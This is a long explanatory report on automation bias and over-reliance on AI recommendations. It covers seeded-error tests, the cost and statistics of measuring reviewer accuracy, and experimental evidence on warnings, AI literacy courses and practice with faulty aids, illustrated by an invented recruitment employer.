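Many organisations already know how often staff agree with the AI, because the software records it, but this figure doesn't show how often staff accept wrong outputs. Suppose two teams each review 180 right outputs and 20 wrong ones. The first accepts all the right outputs and rejects all the wrong ones, so it makes no mistakes. The second accepts all 20 wrong outputs and rejects 20 right ones, so it makes 40 mistakes. Both teams agree with the AI in 90% of cases. The share of outputs that reviewers override in live work has the same weakness.

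*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that agreement doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who had reached the same answer themselves. Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then count how many switch. For numerical answers, they calculate the "weight of advice", which is the change in a person's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the AI's. A recruiter who first scores a candidate at 40, sees the AI's 80 and settles on 60 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This measures influence well, but someone must know the right score to tell whether the influence was good or bad.

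Trust questionnaires don't directly measure over-reliance, because it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, so a recruiter who distrusts the system may still accept its output when short of time. Attitudes do have some predictive value. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people with more negative views of AI missed fewer of its errors but also tended to reject more of its correct suggestions. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. An employer could use such a survey to decide whom to test first, but not to replace the test.

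Course quizzes have a similar problem, because a recruiter can correctly answer that AI systems make mistakes and then miss one when reviewing the next application. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which tested what people could do. A quiz is worth using to check that a recruiter knows what a score of 70 means, but it can't show whether they will notice when the score is wrong.

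Time records don't help much either. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. They also spent the same time on cases they got wrong as on cases they got right.

### Building a baseline test

The employer in this example may already have most of the material for the test. If it tried the system on 300 past applications and the provider's accuracy figure held, it has about 30 wrong recommendations. It can use 20 of them in the test, along with 180 correct ones. Real errors are better than invented ones because they resemble what recruiters will see at work. Recruiters should not be tested on files for which they set the right answers, so hiring managers could set the answers instead, or the employer could give each file only to recruiters who haven't seen it.

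The measured acceptance rate depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. At those rates, people would accept about four of 20 swapped-digit errors and about 14 of 20 rule-based errors. Recruiters would probably find a misread registration number easy to catch and a misapplied job requirement hard to catch. The test should contain each type of error in roughly the same proportion as the system's real errors.

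The test should include some correct outputs that look wrong. For one of the company reports, participants needed to know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The AI's figure for that report was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. In recruitment, such an output might be a correct recommendation to invite a candidate whose job titles are unfamiliar but whose experience fits. If every correct output in the test is obviously correct, the measured under-reliance rate will be too low.

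A test should use the same screen and time limit as ordinary work, and disagreeing with the AI should take the same effort. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the correct value after rejecting a suggestion, participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. If recruiters normally must write a reason before overriding the AI's rejection of a candidate, a test that lets them override it with one click will make them look more vigilant than they are.

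Recruiters can also distort the result by using other AI tools during the test. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current commercial model corrected every error planted in a draft when it was also given the source. A recruiter who pastes each test case into a chatbot may therefore score well without reading anything. The employer should allow chatbots in the test only if recruiters may use them in their daily work.

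The employer also has to decide whether to announce the test. People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the over-reliance rate from an announced session is likely to be too low. Mixing the seeded cases into ordinary work is more realistic, but the employer must tell staff in general terms beforehand and set up the software so that no test decision reaches a real applicant.

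Each of the eight recruiters could judge 25 of the 200 cases, including two or three with wrong outputs. Two or three wrong outputs are far too few to rank individuals, so it makes sense to promise the recruiters in advance that they won't be ranked.

### What the invented employer finds

Suppose the employer runs the test, trains its recruiters and repeats the test with 200 new cases. All the results below are invented.

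| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 180 | 9 (5%) | 27 (15%) |
| Total errors after review | 21 | 35 |
| Total errors with no review | 20 | 20 |

After the course, the recruiters' over-reliance rate fell by a third, but their total errors rose from 21 to 35. They caught four more wrong outputs and rejected 18 more right ones. Accepting every recommendation unread would have led to 20 errors. The course would look like a success if only the over-reliance rate were measured.

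Total errors would be the right measure only if every error cost the same. If accepting a wrong output costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, the errors cost 12A + 9R before training and 8A + 27R after it. Leaving aside the price of the course, training lowers the total cost only if 4A is greater than 18R, which means that accepting a wrong output must cost more than 4.5 times as much as rejecting a right one.

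The same method shows whether review is worth having at all. Before training, the recruiters prevent eight errors and cause nine, so their review is worthwhile if A is more than about 1.1 times R. If A is three times R, the errors add up to 60R with no review, 45R with untrained reviewers and 51R with trained ones. In that case the employer should keep the review but drop the course or replace it with a better one.

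The cost ratio depends on whether the AI recommended rejecting or inviting the candidate. If a recruiter accepts a wrong rejection, the employer loses a suitable nurse, and the nurse loses a chance at the job. If a recruiter overrules a right rejection, an interviewer spends an hour on someone unsuitable. An employer with unfilled nursing posts might easily put that ratio above 4.5. The reverse holds for invitations, where accepting a wrong one wastes an hour and overruling a right one loses a good candidate. The employer should therefore count the two kinds of recommendation separately. A course that teaches recruiters to question rejections could be worthwhile even if one that makes them suspicious of every recommendation isn't.

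The break-even ratio also depends on how often the system is wrong. As the AI improves, staff who are suspicious of all outputs reject more right ones for each error they avoid accepting. Over 10,000 applications with 10% wrong outputs, the trained team would accept 200 fewer errors and reject 900 more right outputs, which again gives a ratio of 4.5. If only 5% of outputs were wrong, the team would accept 100 fewer errors and reject 950 more right outputs, and the ratio would rise to 9.5.

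Peh and colleagues recommend using sensitivity (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, to track how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. It is calculated as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, F is the share of right outputs they reject, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The recruiters score 1.39 before training (H = 40%, F = 5%) and 1.29 after it (H = 60%, F = 15%). They have become more likely to reject outputs without getting any better at telling which ones are wrong. If they had caught 60% of the wrong outputs and still rejected only 5% of the right ones, they would have scored 1.90.

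### How many cases the test needs

The fall from 12 accepted errors to eight could also be due to chance. If the recruiters' true over-reliance rate was 50% in both tests, a gap of four or more in either direction would appear about 27% of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 50 percentage points in the over-reliance rate to a rise of about ten.

The increase in wrongly rejected outputs is much harder to explain by chance. With 180 correct outputs in each test, a rise from nine wrong rejections to 27 would occur less than 1% of the time if staff were no more likely to reject correct outputs than before. So the employer has better evidence that the course did harm than that it did any good.

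To detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40% reliably, the employer needs many more wrong outputs. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of wrong outputs in each test, and p₁ and p₂ are the two over-reliance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or roughly 95.

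If 10% of the cases have wrong outputs, each test needs 950 cases. At six minutes a case, that takes 95 hours, or nearly 12 for each recruiter, and the employer has to run the test twice. Raising the share of wrong outputs to 25% would cut the test to 380 cases and less than five hours per recruiter. The employer would then have to apply the two rates to its real mix of cases before comparing costs. Recruiters might also become more alert if they noticed how many outputs were wrong. Beck and colleagues saw no such effect when they made the first three suggestions all wrong instead of all right, though their participants judged only ten cases.

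The figure of 95 holds only if each judgement is independent, which isn't true when the same reviewers judge many cases. One careless recruiter can account for a large share of the accepted errors. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect". Beck and colleagues used 1.25 when planning their experiment, which would turn 95 into about 119, but the right multiplier for eight recruiters could be much higher. Testing the same people before and after the course helps because stable differences between them largely cancel out, though differences in how they respond to the course remain. Beyond a certain point, giving the same eight people more cases adds little information, and the employer would learn more by pooling results with other customers of the same vendor.

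The two tests should also be equally hard. The employer can split its cases into two sets and give half the recruiters one set first and half the other. If it trains four recruiters a month later than the rest, it can also check whether scores improve simply because people have taken the test before.

Even a small baseline is useful. If recruiters accept 12 of 20 wrong outputs, the true rate is very likely between 36% and 81%, which is enough to show a serious problem with the review. The employer needs a new baseline whenever the vendor replaces the model.

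### How large automation bias is in experiments

Recent experiments have produced very different figures, partly because they measured different things. The largest, by Beck and colleagues, is the one Bengio and colleagues cite. The researchers recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant checked ten emissions figures that the researchers had written themselves but presented as AI suggestions. The results come from the last seven, four of which were wrong.

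The participants handled about two-thirds of these seven suggestions correctly. They would have got 43% right by accepting everything, so their review helped. But every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. They missed 69% of the rule-based errors, which may be due more to the difficulty of emissions accounting than to faith in AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which errors get past reviewers, but weaker evidence of how much automation bias contributes.

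In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared experts' answers with and without AI. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a right one.

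Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is comparable with the invented employer's 6% (12 accepted errors in 200 cases), not its 60%. Some of the 38 switches might also have happened without the AI, because experts don't always give the same answer twice. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

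The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. With a ten-second countdown, experts didn't switch to a wrong answer more often, but their wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown. This suggests an employer should test its reviewers at the pace of a busy week, when their mistakes may be worse.

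*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older, much-cited experiment that found a far larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

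*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows how often readers rated mammograms correctly, and how often they rated brain scans as unremarkable when the AI gave a false alarm.

| Readers | Mammograms: suggestion right | Mammograms: suggestion wrong | Brain scans: without AI | Brain scans: with AI's false alarm |
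|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Right suggestions may have made the radiologists more accurate, which could explain part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers. The brain-scan figures use a better comparison, but each is based on only 30 readings. That is too few to show that very experienced readers are unaffected by wrong suggestions, and fewer than half of the very experienced radiologists' mammogram ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong.

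### Crowdworkers and experts

Much of this research uses crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for small payments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) looked at why studies disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

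One possible reason is that crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if a fictional defendant gets the wrong score. Beck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, and accuracy didn't improve. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but the result also fits their view that people were already trying and found the task difficult. Researchers can also remove the incentive to rush. The 78 professional data annotators in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) received their usual hourly pay.

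Knowledge probably matters more. An experienced recruiter knows what a nurse's registration number looks like and has an opinion about the application before reading the score, while a crowdworker often has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. The more experienced pathologists also gave the AI less weight.

A count of nine studies against four is little guide to the size of the effect, and studies of experts are often too small to detect a moderate one. The mammography experiment also shows that experts can make bad mistakes on a familiar kind of task. Real work has pressures that experiments lack, such as a queue of applications and months of seeing the system get nine out of ten right. Experts can also follow recommendations too rarely, which lost money for the human resources and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

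Bengio and colleagues conclude that how strong automation bias is appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The invented employer therefore can't use a figure from radiology or crowdwork. If it can't test all eight recruiters straight away, it should start with the newest, because the least experienced readers were misled most often in both radiology experiments.

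## Whether warnings and courses help staff catch AI errors

If the baseline test shows that recruiters accept many wrong recommendations, the employer's cheapest options are to put a warning on the assessment screen, spend an hour explaining how the system tends to fail, or send everyone on an AI literacy course. Experiments with these measures have had mixed results. Some warnings reduced over-reliance considerably, mostly on tasks where people could check the AI's answer themselves. Others had no measurable effect or led people to reject more correct answers.

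### Early experiments

The oldest evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directions and sometimes failed to report a problem. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand made fewer commission errors (following wrong directions) but just as many omission errors (missing problems the aid didn't report). Working in pairs didn't help. In 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and others tried similar training on professional aircrews and found no effect.

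A briefing on automation bias might therefore help the hypothetical employer's recruiters catch the misread registration number, but probably not the conflicting employment dates.

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, randomly assigned laypeople to different machine learning tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. No tutorial changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model.

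Gaole He and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and gave some of them a tutorial showing that the advice could be wrong. People who overrated their own ability tended to ignore good advice. The tutorial helped them judge their ability more realistically and use the AI better, but it may have had the opposite effect on people who underrated themselves. An employer that sends all eight recruiters on the same course could therefore make some of them worse at using AI advice.

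### Warnings that an AI makes mistakes

The clearest success for a simple warning comes from Vicente and Matute (2026). *Warning people about the risk of AI error* asked 175 university students to imagine they were clinicians and to sort images of tissue as positive or negative. The students had an easy rule, under which an image was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse for some students. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 images and got ten wrong, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

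The researchers told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommended labels were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. The uninformed students accepted 29% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 13% for those told "20% wrong". The warning did not noticeably increase rejections of correct labels, which were between 1% and 2% in both the uninformed and "20% wrong" groups.

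Vicente and Matute's experiment is decent evidence for disclosing an AI's error rate, but weak evidence for their conclusion that it is better to stress the risk of error than the accuracy. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, and the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Still, an employer loses nothing by telling recruiters that one recommendation in ten is wrong rather than that nine in ten are right.

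In a second experiment with 198 participants, a general message that AI can be wrong and biased also helped, making people less likely to repeat the AI's typical error later, when they worked without the AI. A third experiment added a group that never had AI advice. People with AI advice made more errors than this group even if they had seen the warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

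In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) found that people told to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice performed worse than people given neutral instructions. Across four experiments, 131 people either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did the task alone first and then, on another day, with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate partway through. The researchers randomly assigned who received the sceptical instruction.

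*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind the project, quotes Peters as saying that the instruction hardly affected how people used the advice. The paper's abstract reports that participants' trust rose after the AI got worse, while the summary reports that it fell. Both report that asking for scepticism did not help.

The tasks may explain why one warning worked and the other didn't. Vicente and Matute's students had to show that they could apply the rule before they started, and they made few errors on their own. In Peters and Scharlau's pilot tests, some people never worked out the rules for the shapes, and some found the faces very hard to judge. People who can count cells can act on a warning by counting again, but if they can't tell a real face from a generated one, they can only guess which advice to reject.

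In the experiment closest to the invented employer's situation, *Check the box!* (2023), Cordula Kupfer and colleagues gave participants an AI-based dashboard for preselecting job candidates. Some first read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the candidates' details more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to pick more suitable candidates. Reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking.

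This is promising, but more checking does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Vicente and Matute cite the experiment among those that have not clearly shown that such information protects people's decisions from wrong advice. The experiment still suggests that telling recruiters "this system makes errors" is more useful than telling them "you are responsible for the final decision", which many employers would instinctively write.

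### Lessons about how AI fails

A lesson can warn that an AI makes mistakes and also explain why. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested such a lesson on 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. The 19 students in the intervention group spent an average of just over four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The 17 in the control group spent about a minute reading only a general introduction.

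Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of them wrong, and chose whether to use each answer. Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few students the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The lesson also appeared to do harm, as students who had read it rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

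The title of the paper is therefore a little too firm. The experiment did not detect a reduction in over-reliance, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. The lesson may also work less well in practice than it did in the experiment. Puppart and Aru excluded five students for spending less than 30 seconds on the text, whereas an employer can't exclude recruiters who click through its course without reading it.

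A longer lesson had better results in France. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 from the same school who did not. The workshop covered how chatbots generate text and why they can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils also predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

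Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually one running GPT-4o mini. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 versus 10.3.

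Spotting an incomplete prompt is not quite the same as spotting a wrong output, but both require noticing that something is missing before relying on the result. A more serious weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop classes might already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

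Neither experiment involved adults at work. Recruiters may be less attentive to a long policy or an annual e-learning module than teenagers are in a workshop, or they may learn more from the same lesson because they do the task for a living.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. All the doctors in it had completed 20 hours of AI training, which many organisations would regard as generous. The course covered what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Giving the same course to the invented employer's eight recruiters would take 160 hours of staff time in total.

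The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases each to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

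Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If these scores average all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

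The trial shows that these doctors were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The published results are consistent with three possibilities. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall, training halved the loss. If they would have lost the same 14 points, training did nothing to protect doctors from wrong advice. If they would have lost only seven, training made doctors more willing to rely on the chatbot.

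To distinguish between them, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, and then give half of each group flawed recommendations. The effect of training would be the difference between the trained and untrained doctors' losses from the flawed recommendations. A group without AI would also be useful because the trial, like the mammography experiment, compares wrong advice only with right advice.

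Other recent medical experiments also lack an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of chatbot access with 60 doctors, all trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of a change to how 72 doctors, also all trained, used the chatbot's advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before they worked with a chatbot. Medical schools and hospitals are understandably reluctant to leave people untrained, but they could train half of a group a month later than the rest and test everyone in between.

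### West Point cadets and the public

A comparison between soldiers in training and civilians, which might seem to fill this gap, builds on a survey by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the survey, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least AI background tended slightly towards ignoring the AI. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most.

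A short course could in theory move staff from the first group into the second, but the survey can't show that it would, because it included no teaching. It also measured knowledge only roughly. Familiarity with AI and everyday experience of it made up four-fifths of the score for AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

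These percentages are based on all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. On either measure, the cadets were misled about half as often as the public.

The academy teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the result. They also acknowledge that they can't prove it. Nobody assigned people at random to four years at West Point, and the two groups differed in many other ways:

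- The cadets took the test in May 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.
- The cadets attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries.
- 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.
- In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, little better than tossing a coin.

The last difference matters because people who can't identify an aircraft have little reason to stick to their own answer. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, views on AI and AI background. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If the cadets did better mainly because they knew more about AI, we would expect the better-informed people within each group to have done better too. Selection, military discipline or greater confidence in a first judgement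 could each have produced the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that both groups rejected nearly all of the correct advice. They probably include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The comparison does not show how much the cadets' resistance to wrong advice also kept them from using good advice.

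### Why information may not be enough

The best-supported explanation for the weak results is that people can know an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the uninformed students accepted more of the AI's errors than the other two groups did. Yet when asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, they gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups, 22% against a true figure of 17%.

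Even when the Estonian students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they often failed to find the right one. Across the two groups, they rejected 69 of the 144 wrong answers they saw, but in 47 of those 69 cases they then chose another wrong answer. Errors are also harder to spot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, chatbots state made-up facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, so the wording gives reviewers few clues about where to look.

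Training may also increase confidence faster than skill. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which people with greater AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This is a correlation, and people who were already overconfident may have learned more about AI. In the Estonian experiment, students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no better at spotting its errors. They were also no more confident in their answers to the puzzles, so the experiment only partly supports the idea that training increases confidence faster than skill.

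Wrong advice can create false confidence even without training. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. Their willingness to admit that they didn't know was 44% without AI and 3% with it. Paying them for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%.

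Employers can therefore learn little about a course's effect by asking recruiters what they think of it. Among the pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study, answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with marks on the science problems.

The effects of training may plausibly fade over time, but these experiments largely did not test this. Most tested people immediately after the warning or lesson, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. The effect of Vicente and Matute's warning lasted through a single session. Uninformed students followed the AI's errors more often as the session went on, while those who had heard "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as at the start. However, one session of sixty images is weak evidence about months of daily reviews. An employer can check whether its own training lasts by repeating the seeded-error test after three and six months.

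Finally, a lesson may make people suspicious of good advice as well as bad. The table compares groups with and without instruction in the three experiments that allow this comparison. For the French pupils, incomplete prompts count as bad advice and complete ones as good advice.

| Experiment | Bad advice accepted, without instruction | Bad advice accepted, with instruction | Good advice rejected, without instruction | Good advice rejected, with instruction |
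|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 55.9% | 48.7% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Vicente and Matute, "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Clerc and colleagues | 66.7% | 51.5% | 20.8% | 25.6% |

Only the Estonian lesson clearly increased the rejection of good advice. General suspicion is a reasonable explanation, although Puppart and Aru doubt it because suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance did fall by seven points in their sample, but the experiment was too small to show whether that fall was real.

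Two short texts about AI errors can differ greatly in how many right recommendations they lead people to reject. The invented employer's system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations and 9,000 right ones a year. If its recruiters changed by as many percentage points as the Estonian students, they would accept 72 fewer errors and reject about 1,600 more right recommendations, or 22 for every error they avoided. If they changed as much as the Spanish-speaking students who heard "20% wrong", they would accept 160 fewer errors and reject about 54 more right recommendations. These figures are not forecasts, because neither group resembles recruiters closely enough.

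### What helped

In most of the successful experiments, people could check the AI's answer. Vicente and Matute's students could count the cells, and Chiang and Yin's tutorial helped only those who were good at the task. A warning gives such people a reason to check, but it only adds doubt for people who lack the skill or information to judge an output.

Several of the helpful lessons were also specific. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text reduced over-reliance by cautioning people that the AI became less accurate on unfamiliar data, so readers could tell when to be careful. But specificity does not seem essential. Vicente and Matute's general warning had some effect, and Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

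The French workshop and Chiang and Yin's interactive tutorial had people work with an AI as well as read about it. Practice may therefore have contributed as much to their success as information did, and neither experiment fully separates the two effects.

The invented employer could apply this without buying a course. A notice on the screen could say, "About one recommendation in ten is wrong. The system often misreads registration numbers on scanned documents, so find the number yourself before you confirm a rejection." Recruiters would then know how often to expect an error, where it is likely to be and what to compare it with, whereas "AI can make mistakes" gives them nothing to check. The employer would have to take the error rate and the known weakness from the provider's instructions or its own test of 300 applications, and revise the notice when an update changes either.

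Even a good notice covers only known errors, and an inexperienced recruiter can't learn from it how to judge nursing qualifications. If the baseline test shows that recruiters miss errors because they don't know what a valid qualification looks like, half a day with an experienced nursing recruiter would probably help more than half a day on how AI works.

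## Whether practice on wrong outputs works better

A recruiter may have read that the screening system misreads registration numbers but never had to catch the mistake. In a practice session, staff review cases the system got wrong, commit to a decision and then learn the right answer. In laboratory experiments, such practice has prevented some mistakes that a warning alone did not. The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of error people had practised on, and the participants were mainly students and crowdworkers, not professionals doing their own jobs.

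### Practising on an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by looking up gas flows and tank levels. They had already spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand.

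During training, the researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. It never failed for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the researchers gave each student feedback on which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Event in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also met two missed faults |
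|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the 10th fault (no alarm) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the 13th fault (no alarm) | 22% | 18% |
| Made the wrong repair for the 14th fault (wrong diagnosis) | About 74% | About 74% |

Each group had only about a dozen students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap at the 10th fault is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who had practised with faults the aid missed also looked up more readings while the aid was silent, 19 a minute compared with 14. The other group had caught up by the 13th fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the 10th, so the training mattered most for the first failure.

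Practice on faults the aid missed did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), described by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

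Other researchers found the same limit when they trained 45 people for three and a half hours and tested them a week later. People who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very likely to be misled when it gave a wrong diagnosis instead. The groups started the three-hour test with different levels of trust in the aid, depending on their training, but those differences disappeared by the end.

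Practising on wrong diagnoses can make people less likely to follow later ones. In a further experiment with 88 engineering students, half saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, two of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one before. The first group's trust fell after the early wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover, but their checking stayed more thorough even after that.

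Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. So even when a log records that a recruiter opened a file, the recruiter may not have taken it in.

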